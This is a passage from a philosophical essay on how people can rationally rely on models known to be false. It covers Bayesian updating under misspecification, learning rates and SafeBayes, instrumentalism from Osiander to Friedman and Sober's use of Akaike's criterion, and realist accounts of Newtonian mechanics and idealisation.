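Y = α(1010 − X)ⁿ + ε

α and n are numbers that scientists estimate from data, and ε is random error. The formula rests on idealisations that no real storm satisfies, so scientists know in advance that it is false for every choice of α and n. By the laws of probability, they should give every version a probability of zero. Updating would leave that probability at zero, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the earlier probability by another number. Yet statisticians routinely give such hypotheses positive probabilities.

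Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses doesn't help someone who knows that the other models are false. Sprenger (2019) points out in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* that she would have to put all her credence on this extra hypothesis, so she could not prefer one of the other models to another. The extra hypothesis also doesn't predict any particular data, so its probability is hard to update when data come in.

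The objection doesn't apply to every use of a false model. An earlier draft, *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend 2016), distinguishes false hypotheses of interest from false background assumptions. If someone weighs an object and wrongly assumes that the scale's errors follow a perfect bell curve, the object still has a mass, and "it weighs 2 kilograms" may be true. But if someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, there is no constant rate for the slope to describe. The doctor's question about the infection and the seller's about demand are like the question about mass, so the doctor and the seller can still use their expected-utility calculations, although a bad background assumption may distort their probabilities.

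For hypotheses that are false, Vassend proposes reading the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is closer to the truth than any other on the list. How closeness should be measured depends on what the user wants. Someone designing a building to withstand storms wants to keep the largest error in predicted wind speed small. If she considers only straight lines, and knows that wind speed changes slowly with pressure, she can give very steep lines a probability of zero. If she cared only about being exactly right at some pressure, no matter which, steep lines would do better, because they are more likely to cross the true curve somewhere. On Vassend's reading, goals therefore affect both probabilities and utilities, whereas standard decision theory lets them affect only the utilities.

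Alternatively, a model's probability could be the probability that it would be true if one of the models on the list were true. Vassend takes this counterfactual reading from Sprenger's earlier work and makes it precise by considering the possible world most like ours in which one of the models is true. He shows that the two readings are equivalent in the sense that any ranking of models by closeness to the truth yields a ranking of possible worlds, and vice versa.

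Sprenger's own version begins with how people reason from a supposition. If a die is fair, the chance of two sixes in two rolls is 1/36, and this is correct even when the die on the table is loaded. He thinks all probabilities in Bayesian statistics work like this. A statistician who assigns a credence of 0.3 to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time is reporting the credence she would have if every toss were independent and had the same chance of heads. She isn't committed to any bet on the real coin. Sprenger doesn't say which credences she should start with, and he considers this an advantage because Bayesians disagree about it.

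These readings explain what the numbers mean, but they don't show that maximising expected utility with them is a good way to choose. If none of the hypotheses is true, an act's expected utility is an average over situations that will not arise. Suppose an engineer has two models of a flood, which predict crests of 2 and 3 metres, but the river will reach 8 metres. The second model is closer to the truth, but a levee designed with it would still fail.

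Sprenger recognises this gap. He compares a statistical model to the simple equations for a cannonball's flight, which an engineer corrects for air resistance using experience and judgement. He says that confidence in a model's predictions should depend on how well it captures the causes that matter. So a person who uses hypothetical credences in a decision also needs actual grounds for thinking the model adequate, as Gao's Mary did when she relied on Newton's second law.

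### Where updating leads when every model is false

Robert Berk showed in 1966 what happens to such credences as data accumulate. For each hypothesis θ, let d(θ) be its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. To find it, take the logarithm of the true probability of each possible observation divided by its probability according to θ, and average over the observations the world actually produces. After n observations, as Gelman and Shalizi (2013) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the updated credence in θ is roughly proportional to

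P(θ) × exp(−n·d(θ))

Because n is in the exponent, the hypotheses with the lowest divergence end up with nearly all the credence. If one hypothesis is true, its divergence is zero, so it gets nearly all the credence. If none is true, updating usually favours the closest one by this measure.

This result has conditions. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) notes that earlier convergence results fail if every hypothesis the agent gives any credence has infinite divergence. A hypothesis has infinite divergence if, for example, it gives zero probability to something that sometimes happens. Newton's laws would do this if they were used to predict an instrument's exact reading, since any reading that differed in the last decimal place would refute them. An astronomer who wants to update on Newtonian predictions therefore has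 to add an error term.

Even when the result applies, weighing hypotheses by their probability can lead to bad bets. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers someone who thinks that a coin lands heads either 20 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. The coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by four, and each tail divides them by four. If she sees 55 heads in 100 tosses, heads are ahead by ten, so she favours 80 per cent by 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one. A fair coin gives heads or tails a lead of at least ten in about 37 per cent of runs of 100 tosses. She would pay 75 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads, and would lose an average of 25 cents per bet. If she kept watching, her near-certainty would switch between the two hypotheses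 forever.

This example also counts against combining Vassend's closeness reading with ordinary updating. By any measure that treats heads and tails alike, 80 per cent is the closer hypothesis if and only if the coin lands heads more than half the time. Someone who started out thinking that every bias was equally likely would, after 55 heads in 100 tosses, have a credence of about 0.84 that the coin favours heads, or odds of about five to one. Ordinary updating on the two false hypotheses gives odds of a million to one. Vassend notes at the end of his paper that the standard arguments for ordinary updating depend on the standard reading of probability, and that on his reading another rule might sometimes be rational, but this example suggests that another rule is sometimes necessary.

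The hypothesis with the lowest divergence may also be the wrong one to use for a particular decision. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 per cent of days, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a hailstorm that destroys roofs. Model A gives the right chance of rain but puts the yearly chance of such a storm at 0.01 per cent. Model B gives the right chance of a storm but puts the daily chance of rain at 33 per cent. If all these events are independent, fifty years of records will almost certainly favour model A by more than a million to one, because each year provides 365 observations of whether it rains and only one of whether such a storm occurs. A homeowner can insure against a $100,000 loss from a storm for $500 a year. Her true expected loss is $1,000 a year, so she should buy the policy. If she relied on model A, she would calculate an expected loss of $10 and turn it down.

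One alternative is to choose the weights by how well the models predict together. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on Gelman's statistics blog, warns that when none of the candidate models is true, methods designed to find a true one will eventually put all their weight on the closest, which can be arbitrarily far from the truth. The post recommends stacking, which chooses the combination of models that best predicts observations left out when fitting them. Applied to many tosses of the fair coin, stacking would give each hypothesis about half the weight, and the mixture would correctly give heads a probability of about one half. But stacking would not help the homeowner much if her records contained no hailstorm.

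### When updating becomes too confident

Updating can also lead someone to the best available hypothesis but leave her overconfident about how precise her estimate is. Suppose she takes 100 measurements and accidentally enters each of them twice, and her model treats the 200 entries as independent. With little prior information, her estimate will be the same as if she had entered each measurement once, but her margin of error will be too small by a factor of √2. An interval that she thinks has a 95 per cent chance of containing the truth will contain it only about 83 per cent of the time. Taking more measurements won't fix this if she enters those twice as well.

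She could correct the mistake by giving each entry half its usual weight. Statisticians do this by raising the probability of the data to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(data | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Here η = ½ corrects the error exactly. For the person watching the fair coin, η = 0.1 would turn odds of a million to one into four to one, close to the five to one an open-minded observer would give.

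Grünwald and van Ommen tested how badly ordinary updating can go wrong in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. In their main experiment, they generated data in which an outcome depended on four variables plus random noise, then gave a Bayesian program up to 50 or up to 100 candidate variables. When the program's assumptions were correct, it did very well. In the other version, a coin toss decided whether each data point was an ordinary one, with twice the usual noise variance, or an "easy" one, with every value exactly zero. This violated the program's assumption that the noise was the same everywhere.

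The program favoured models with far too many variables, even though the easy points lay exactly on the line it was meant to find. It predicted badly and overestimated how accurate its predictions would be. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed considerably more data when it had 100 variables to choose from than when it had 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with an unlimited number of variables it would never recover, although their experiments don't prove this.

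This happened because of how the program combined its models. The complicated models nearly agreed at the easy points and disagreed elsewhere, so a mixture of them could be confident in some places and uncertain in others. The data required this, and no single model on the list could do it. Updating favored the mixture because it assigned higher probabilities to the actual data than the best single model did, even though it predicted the outcome less accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary updating is fine for someone who wants to forecast probabilities and be scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, but not for someone who wants to keep squared errors small.

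Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. It tries a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current credences would predict the next observation. It then keeps the value of η with the best total score. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage the mixture gained by combining bad ones. In an illustration with 100 data points and curves of up to 50 terms, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as much data with the false assumption as with the correct one, which is about what one would expect, since half of the points carried almost no information. When the assumptions were correct, it did only slightly worse than ordinary updating.

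Grünwald and van Ommen (journal version 2017) admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and they say that further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur with real data. So their experiments show that Bayesian regression can fail badly because of a false assumption that many users would consider minor, but not that it usually fails. Standard alternatives to Bayesian model choice, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the same data.

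Statisticians still disagree about how to choose the learning rate η. Grünwald and van Ommen found that empirical Bayes, one Bayesian way of learning η from the data, did terribly. Lee, Liu and Nicholls nevertheless develop a Bayesian method that treats η as another unknown in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025). *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) proposes choosing η by how accurately the resulting credences capture a causal effect, when the user wants to know that effect. Jewson's March 2026 review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that no single learning rate can in general correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model at once.

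Jewson also describes a more radical change, which replaces the probability of the data with a measure of loss. Credence in θ is then proportional to P(θ) × exp(−loss), where the loss can be whatever the user cares about, such as the number of patients she would misclassify. This deals with another weakness of ordinary updating, in which a single wild observation can move the estimate a long way because the model gave it almost no probability. The user also doesn't have to suppose that any θ is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker justified the rule in 2016 by showing that, on one measure, it gives the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to one's earlier credences. The user's goals therefore affect the credences themselves, as Vassend thought they should.

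The user then has to decide how fast to learn from the data. Multiplying every loss by ten doesn't change which hypothesis is best, but it makes her far more confident in it, and the rule doesn't determine which scale is right. Jewson calls the field new and fast-moving, and warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

### Checking a model instead of believing it

Gelman and Shalizi think statisticians should stop treating the probability of a model as the probability that it is true. They say most statisticians don't believe their models, so their prior credence in the whole set of models is "not 1 but 0". Gelman and Shalizi regard a prior distribution as part of the model, useful for keeping its estimates from overreacting to quirks of the data. They think a statistician should update within the model and then check it by simulating new data sets from the fitted model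 and seeing whether they look like the real one.

Their main example is a study of voting and income in the United States. They began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the model's predictions against the survey data, the two didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary between states, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

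In his 2016 draft, Vassend called this "an admission of defeat", because it leaves the probabilities without any meaning. That seems too harsh if the goal is to make decisions. A campaign manager deciding where to send canvassers needs reasonable credences about how people will vote. If the model's voting forecasts have passed checks, she can use them as her own credences when she calculates expected utilities, without giving any credence to the model itself.

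But a check can only reveal errors that would show up in the data. If a destructive hailstorm has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, fifty years of records have about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. If they contain none, checking them would give no evidence against the model that puts the chance at one in ten thousand. A homeowner deciding whether to insure her roof would learn more from the hail records of other towns with a similar climate.

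## The view that predictive success is enough

Instrumentalists regard a scientific theory as a tool for making predictions. They think a person may rely on a theory that predicts well even if it is false, much as a campaign manager might use a voting model that has passed its checks. Writers in this tradition have disagreed about how much of a theory its user should believe, with answers ranging from none of it to everything it implies about what people can observe.

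### Osiander and Duhem

Nicolaus Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), which argued that the Earth moves around the sun, opened with an unsigned note. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian overseeing the book's printing, had added it, apparently without Copernicus's consent. He wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with observation. Johannes Kepler, who thought the Earth really moved, made Osiander's authorship public in 1609.

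Osiander pointed out that astronomers already had two hypotheses about the sun's apparent motion. On one, the sun moves round a circle of radius R whose centre lies a distance e from the Earth. On the other, it rides on a small circle of radius e, whose centre moves round the Earth at distance R. If the line from the small circle's centre to the sun always points the same way, then both hypotheses give the sun's position as

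x = R cos θ + e,  y = R sin θ

where θ is the angle travelled. No observation of the sun's position could favour either hypothesis, so Osiander said that astronomers would take whichever was easier to grasp. Someone compiling an almanac would lose nothing by following this advice. The choice between a moving and a stationary Earth was different, because if the Earth moves, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift in 1838.

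The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a more general version of the view in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, that represents a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. If physicists tried instead to explain those laws by describing the reality behind them, he argued, they would first have to settle what that reality is made of, and would take on all the disputes of metaphysics. But Duhem thought theories were more than conveniences. He believed that, as physics improved, its way of grouping laws came closer to a "natural classification" that reflected real relations among things, although no physicist could prove it. He thought a theory encouraged this belief most when it predicted a law that nobody had yet observed, a kind of success that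 Osiander gave astronomers no reason to expect.

### Vaihinger's fictions

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger distinguished hypotheses from fictions in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911). A scientist offers a hypothesis as true and looks for evidence that it is. She knows from the start that a fiction is false, justifies it by its usefulness, and removes it before stating her final result. Adam Smith's assumption that people in business act only from self-interest was a fiction, in Vaihinger's view, because Smith knew that they have other motives. Vaihinger used the term "semi-fictions" for fictions that contradict only the facts, and "full fictions" for those that also contradict themselves.

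His examples of full fictions include the infinitely small quantities of early calculus. To find the slope of the curve y = x², a mathematician of the seventeenth century would increase x by a tiny amount e and divide the change in y by e:

((x + e)² − x²)/e = 2x + e

He then dropped e and gave the slope as 2x. That answer is exactly right, even though he had assumed that e was not zero when he divided by it and then treated it as zero when he dropped it.

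However, a result can be wrong even if the fiction used to derive it no longer appears in it. If e is zero, then e = 2e, and dividing both sides by e gives 1 = 2, which contains no e. Similarly, the contractor who treats the ground as flat orders slightly too much wire, even though her order does not mention flatness. She needs some independent reason to think that the error is small.

### Believing only what can be observed

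Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), requires more belief than Vaihinger's fictions do. It holds that a scientist who accepts a theory must believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning correct in everything it implies about observable things and events. Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes van Fraassen's insistence that this includes events nobody ever observes. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons therefore believes that it is right about every track in every detector, past and future, but need not believe that electrons exist.

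Van Fraassen added that accepting a theory involves a commitment to approach new phenomena using its concepts. Paglieri argues that acceptance in this sense is a compound of a belief and a commitment, so philosophers need not recognise a new mental attitude. The commitment also extends well beyond a single practical task, unlike the acceptance that Bratman described.

Constructive empiricism explains how someone can rely on a theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things, but it does not explain how engineers can rely on Newton's laws. Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 seconds of arc per century more than those laws predict, and nobody who knows this can believe that they are empirically adequate. The flat-earth hypothesis fails even more obviously, since people can watch ships disappear below the horizon. An engineer or a surveyor can believe only that her model is adequate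 for a purpose, meaning good enough for one stated use.

### Friedman's billiard player

In a 1953 essay on method, the economist Milton Friedman argued that models should be judged by their predictions. Critics had objected that standard theory assumes managers compare the cost of making one more unit with the income from selling it, when real managers do not. Friedman replied that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, so economists should ask whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose at hand. He thought they could find out only by seeing whether the theory predicts accurately enough. He went further and claimed that an important theory must have descriptively false assumptions, because it explains a great deal with very little and so leaves out almost everything.

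Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations for the balls' motion, estimates the angles accurately by eye and solves the equations in an instant. Nobody thinks he does this, but he would not be an expert unless he somehow arrived at much the same shots. Friedman argued that firms likewise act roughly as if they calculated how to maximise their expected returns, because firms that do much worse lose money and tend to close.

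The player's expertise supports the hypothesis only under the conditions in which he acquired it. Suppose the owner fits softer cushions to the table. A player who solved the equations would put in the new value for the bounce and play as well as before, but one who relies on practice would miss shots until he adjusted. An observer who had seen him play only on the old table would have predicted his shots very accurately, with no warning that the predictions were about to fail.

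Friedman also discussed falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body dropped from rest falls a distance s = ½gt² in time t. By this formula a baseball takes 2.02 seconds to fall 20 metres. With air resistance it takes about 2.06, so the formula is good enough for most purposes. From 3,000 metres the formula gives 25 seconds, but the ball would take more than a minute. For a feather the formula fails even over a short drop. Friedman concluded that nobody can call air pressure "small" or "large" in itself, and that a hypothesis must include the circumstances in which its formula works.

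This is sensible, but it makes his rule about assumptions hard to follow, because people usually have to decide whether to rely on a model before they see the result. He held that the assumption of a vacuum is false for a feather because the formula doesn't work, and that people go wrong when they reason in the other direction. But suppose someone who has never dropped a crumpled sheet of paper has to predict how long it will take to fall. She has to judge how badly the assumption of a vacuum misdescribes this fall by considering how light the paper is and how much air it will catch.

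### Three things an assumption might mean

In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, the philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) traced Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. The sentence "there is no air resistance" can express any of them.

As a negligibility assumption, "there is no air resistance" means that air resistance makes too little difference to matter. This is true of a baseball dropped from a roof, if a couple of hundredths of a second are unimportant. As a domain assumption, it means that the theory applies only where there is no air resistance, so it has no implications for a feather in a living room. As a heuristic assumption, it simplifies the first stage of the work, in which a physicist calculates the fall without air before adding the effect of the air later.

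How someone should use a prediction depends on which kind of assumption it rests on. If the assumption ignores a factor whose effect is negligible, she can use the prediction as it stands. If the assumption marks out a domain, she must first check that her own case falls inside it. If the assumption is heuristic, she should wait for the later stages of the calculation. Musgrave's distinction also counts against Friedman's claim that more important theories have more unrealistic assumptions. A theory whose domain assumption is hardly ever true hardly ever applies, which makes it less important.

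Negligibility assumptions are the most useful of these for explaining reliance on false models, and when understood correctly they may not be false. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, develops Musgrave's point with the assumption that an economy has no foreign trade. This is nearly always false of a real country. But an economist who assumes it may be claiming that foreign trade has a negligible effect on what she wants to predict, and that claim may be true. It may be true for a client who wants to know next year's inflation to the nearest percentage point but false for one who wants it to the nearest tenth.

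Mäki adds that a factor can be negligible in a second sense, by being irrelevant to the mechanism the model isolates. An economist who wants to show how a tax affects rents may leave out foreign trade because it plays no part in that mechanism, even if it has a large effect on rents this year. Her model might explain the tax's effect very well. But a landlord who used it to forecast his income would get an inaccurate forecast, because he needs the omitted factors to be negligible in the first sense.

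People may calculate with the false sentence without ever stating the true one, as Mary does with Newton's law, but they still need grounds for the true one.

### When a false assumption predicts better than a true one

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought little was at stake between instrumentalists and their opponents, because if true theories predict best, then people who want accurate predictions and people who want the truth should look for the same theories. But Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that a false model can be expected to predict better than a true one, drawing on a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Sober (2002) used the result to revive instrumentalism in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*.

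Suppose a farmer wants to know how much a new fertiliser will change her yield. The change varies from plot to plot, with a true average of 0.1 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1 tonne. She doesn't know the true average, but she has independent results from 25 plots. If she assumes that the average effect is zero, she is wrong by 0.1, so her squared error is 0.01. If she uses the average of her 25 results, her squared error will depend on which plots she happened to test, and its expected value is

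σ²/n = 1/25 = 0.04

where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of plots. On average, then, the false assumption has a quarter of the squared error. It keeps its advantage until she has tested more than 100 plots, when σ²/n drops below 0.01. For predicting the yield of one new plot the advantage is much smaller, because the plots' own variation adds 1 to both figures, making them 1.01 and 1.04.

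The losing model is the true claim that the fertiliser has some average effect, which the farmer must estimate. She would do best if she knew that the effect was 0.1, but the model doesn't specify that number, and her estimate from a small sample is likely to be further from it than zero is. Sober therefore separates models, which leave some numbers open, from fitted models, in which the data have filled those numbers in. His slogan is "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". If the farmer's results average 0.3 tonnes, then "the effect is 0.3" and "the effect is zero" are both false, but zero is closer to the truth. The false model wins because it leads her to a more accurate answer, so people who care about truth have no reason to object.

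### What Akaike's criterion estimates

The farmer cannot make this comparison herself, because she doesn't know that the true average is 0.1. Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict from the data it has to fit. For a model M, the estimate is

log P(data | L(M)) − k

L(M) is the version of M that makes the data most probable, and k is the number of adjustable quantities in M. The estimate is of how well M predicts on average when someone repeatedly fits it to one set of data and uses it to predict another of the same size.

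The farmer's model shows why it is right to subtract k. She chose her estimate to suit the 25 results, so it fits them better than the true average does, by an average of ½ on the logarithmic scale. It predicts 25 new results less well than the true average would, again by an average of ½. Its fit to the old data therefore overstates its success with new data by 1 on average. Each further adjustable quantity adds approximately another 1.

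Sober applies this way of thinking to two large populations of corn plants. Their average heights are surely not exactly equal, yet scientists often test the hypothesis that they are, and sometimes decline to reject it. In his example, the sampled plants average 62 inches in one population and 64 in the other. A scientist who assumes equal averages will estimate both at 63. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 inches and she measured ten plants from each population. Allowing the averages to differ improves the fit by 0.4 on the logarithmic scale but adds one adjustable quantity, so Akaike's criterion favours the assumption that they are equal. If she had measured 40 plants from each and found the same two averages, the improvement would be 1.6, and the criterion would favour the true model, in which the averages differ.

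Biologists do something similar when they test whether DNA has changed at the same rate in two lineages. The hypothesis that the rates are exactly equal is almost certainly false, and the alternative, that they are either equal or unequal, must be true. As Sober says, the tests would be pointless if the biologists only wanted to know which hypothesis was true, but they make sense as a way to find out which one predicts better.

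But the criterion is not a very reliable way for the farmer to decide whether to ignore the fertiliser's effect. If she uses it with 25 plots, she assumes the effect is zero unless her sample average is more than about 0.28 tonnes from zero. The table gives the average squared error of three policies for a small true effect and a larger one.

| Policy with 25 plots | True average 0.1 | True average 0.5 |
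|---|---|---|
| Assume zero | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Use the sample average | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Let Akaike's criterion choose | 0.03 | 0.06 |

When the effect is small, the criterion does better than always using the sample average but much worse than always assuming zero. When the effect is larger, it does worse than always using the sample average. Assuming zero gives a smaller expected error than using the sample average only if the true effect is smaller than σ/√n, which is 0.2 tonnes here and is also the typical size of the error in her sample average. So the false assumption helps when the neglected effect is too small for her sample to detect reliably. To be confident that the effect is that small, she needs some further reason, such as trials on other farms or knowledge of what the fertiliser contains.

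If she has such a reason, she need not rely on a false assumption. Suppose her credences about the average effect form a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. To maximize expected utility, she should multiply her sample average by one fifth. Her average squared error will then be 0.008, slightly lower than if she assumed zero. Sober objects that Bayesians can never find "the effect is zero" more probable than the broader claim that includes it. That is true, but a Bayesian who wants a good prediction doesn't have to choose between the two. The false assumption may still be worth using because it is simpler.

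More accurate predictions may also not improve her decisions. If the fertiliser costs the equivalent of 0.05 tonnes of yield, she should buy it, because it adds 0.1 tonnes. She would never buy it if she assumed it had no effect, but would buy it about 60 per cent of the time if she trusted her sample average.

### Why past success is not enough

Akaike's theorem rests on assumptions that Sober says are empirical claims about the problem at hand. One of them, which he compares to Hume's principle of the uniformity of nature, is that the new data will come from the same source as the old. The relation between the quantities must stay the same, and so must the range of cases and how often each occurs. Soft cushions break the first condition, because the same stroke no longer sends the ball to the same place. Dropping a baseball from an aeroplane breaks the second. The laws of motion and air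 resistance have not changed, but someone who had tested s = ½gt² only from rooftops would find that it failed. So the theorem helps people compare models if they already have reason to think that future cases will be like past ones, but it does not show that a model will go on predicting well.

In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot (2016) raises a related worry about a later argument in which Sober defends simplicity by appealing to how well methods like Akaike's behave as the data increase without limit. The farmer has only 25 plots, and good behaviour in the limit does not settle what she should do with them.

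A long run of successes can be weak evidence even when nothing in the world has changed. If 10,000 people guess at random each year whether the stock market will rise or fall, with an even chance of being right each time, about ten of them will be right ten years running, and investors will hear about those ten. Van Fraassen similarly argued that current scientific theories are successful because scientists abandon the ones that fail. This explains why the surviving theories have succeeded so far, but a person deciding whether to rely on one needs a reason to expect its next prediction to be right, and the explanation alone doesn't provide one.

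Friedman's argument about firms is stronger because it describes a process that is still going on. If unprofitable firms keep closing, the survivors should continue to behave roughly as if they maximised their returns. The hypothesis is likely to fail where this process is blocked. A firm kept open by government subsidies can waste money for decades, so an economist should hesitate to predict its behaviour this way, however well the hypothesis has worked elsewhere. But here she is relying on something she believes to be true, that competition removes wasteful firms.

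Mary has a different kind of reason to trust Newton's laws. Relativity implies that their errors at low speeds are roughly proportional to the square of the speed divided by the square of the speed of light. At 11 km per second, about the speed of a spacecraft leaving for the moon, that ratio is around one part in a billion. She would have reason to expect a small error even if nobody had ever flown there. The surveyor can calculate her error from the formula for a sphere. Both use a better theory to decide how far to trust a worse one, whereas Osiander's astronomers had no better theory.

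People who have only one theory can still look for more than accurate predictions. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, argue that Akaike's methods rely on too limited an idea of empirical success, and that a good theory also lets scientists measure the same quantity in different ways and get answers that agree. Newton's theory does this for the moon and bodies falling on Earth. The moon's acceleration towards the Earth, calculated from the size and period of its orbit, is 0.00272 metres per second squared. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the acceleration at the ground should be about 3,600 times greater, or roughly 9.8 metres per second squared. Experiments with falling bodies also give 9.8. An instrumentalist could count this agreement as one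 more successful prediction, but many philosophers think it would be very surprising unless at least part of Newton's theory were true.

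## The view that false theories succeed through what is true in them

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, even in what they imply about things nobody can observe. Their best-known argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* presents this as an inference to the best explanation, in which it is reasonable to believe realism because it explains the success of science better than anything else does.

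Many successful theories have turned out to be false, so most realists now defend the narrower claim that these theories succeeded because of what is true in them. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. His equations correctly imply that the front of a window reflects about 4 per cent of the light that hits it head-on. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether, which does not exist, but the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism. According to Saatsi and Vickers's *Miraculous Success?* (2011), most realists think that what Fresnel got right fully accounts for his success.

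A lens designer can therefore keep using Fresnel's equations even though the ether does not exist. But when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's speed through the ether in 1887, they relied on the false part of the theory and did not find the effect they expected. Someone who knows which part of a false theory is true can tell in advance where it will fail.

P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender objected in 2004 that realists who use the no-miracles argument ignore base rates. Suppose only 1 in 100 theories is true, true theories always pass their tests, and 1 in 20 false theories passes by luck. Of 10,000 theories, 100 true and 495 false theories will pass, so only 17 per cent of the successful theories will be true. Many realists count only novel predictions as successes, and a false theory is less likely to get these right. If only 1 in 1,000 false theories passes,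 91 per cent of the successful theories will be true. But nobody knows what proportion of theories is true or what proportion of false theories passes, so realists have a stronger case when they can identify the true part of a particular theory.

### Newton's laws as a limit of relativity

They can do this for Newton's mechanics. Newton took the momentum of a body to be its mass times its velocity, mv. In relativity it is

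p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²) = mv(1 + v²/2c² + …)

where c is the speed of light. Newton's formula is the leading term, just as the flat-earth formula is the leading term for the circumference of a circle on a sphere. For Mary's lunar module, Newton's figure is too low by about two-thirds of a part in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light it is 0.5 per cent too low, and at half the speed of light 13 per cent.

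Newton's law of gravity is a similar limit. It is accurate when GM/rc² is small, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the attracting body, r is the distance from its centre and c is the speed of light. This ratio is less than one part in a billion at the Earth's surface and about two parts in a million at the sun's.

Even errors this small can matter. In Newton's physics, good clocks run at the same rate everywhere. According to Ohio State University, relativity predicts that the clocks on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites lose about 7 microseconds a day because they are moving and gain about 45 because gravity is weaker at their height, a net gain of 38. When the first caesium clock went into orbit in June 1977, some people still doubted that the effect was real. Matters of Gravity, a physics newsletter, reports that engineers ran the clock for about 20 days before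 switching on the correction. During that time the clock gained 442.5 parts in 10¹², or about 38 microseconds a day.

Light travels about 11 km in 38 microseconds. GPS receivers calculate their distance from a satellite by timing its signal, so without a correction that distance would be wrong by a further 11 km each day. (The error in the receiver's position could be smaller, because a receiver can cancel part of an error that all the satellites share.)

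The clock's proportional error is smaller than the error in Mary's momentum, but the engineers can't ignore it because it grows every day and the satellites' clocks are otherwise accurate to about 4 billionths of a second a day. Mary can ignore her error because nobody measures fuel to one part in a billion.

*The Relativistic framework of Positioning systems* (2007) describes the customary approach as keeping a Newtonian framework and adding relativistic effects to it. If realists are right that Newton's mechanics succeeds because of what is true in it, this is a sensible way to use the theory.

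But nobody could have calculated these corrections in 1850. Kyle Stanford (2006) and other critics complain that realists pick out the true parts of old theories with hindsight, by looking for what current theories have kept. This is a serious problem for anyone who must act before a better theory exists.

### Idealisations that scientists remove and idealisations they keep

Ernan McMullin (1985) described a kind of evidence that does not depend on hindsight. A scientist can remove a model's simplifications one at a time and see whether its predictions improve. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, gives the example of using an ideal pendulum as a model of his grandfather's clock. For a pendulum of length L that swings by a tiny angle without friction, the period is 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it swings by an angle θ to each side, measured in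 radians, the period is

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + …)

A clock whose pendulum swings 3 degrees to each side will therefore lose about 15 seconds a day compared with the simple formula. Its owner can also correct the formula for air resistance. McMullin argued that if the simple model merely happened to fit the data, we would have no reason to expect such corrections to work. They usually do work, so the model is probably right about at least some of the real object's structure.

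But scientists don't intend to remove every idealisation. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) distinguishes three types, and *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) argues that each has its own justification. Galilean idealisations, such as the frictionless pendulum, make a calculation manageable until somebody can do a better one.

Minimalist idealisations include only the main causes, and scientists may keep them permanently. The Ising model, for example, treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down and affect only their neighbours. It helps physicists understand why iron stops being a magnet above a certain temperature, and a more realistic description of iron might obscure the reason. Scientists may also use several incompatible models of the same thing. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid when they estimate its total energy, but as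 particles in separate orbits when they explain why some nuclei are unusually stable.

These differences matter to anyone who relies on the models. The clock's owner can estimate the error in his simple formula by calculating the next term. An engineer who used the Ising model to find the exact temperature at which a particular steel part loses its magnetism would probably get the wrong answer, because the model leaves out most of what distinguishes one metal from another. A physicist with two models of the nucleus needs to know which one suits her question.

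### Whether some falsehoods need no correction

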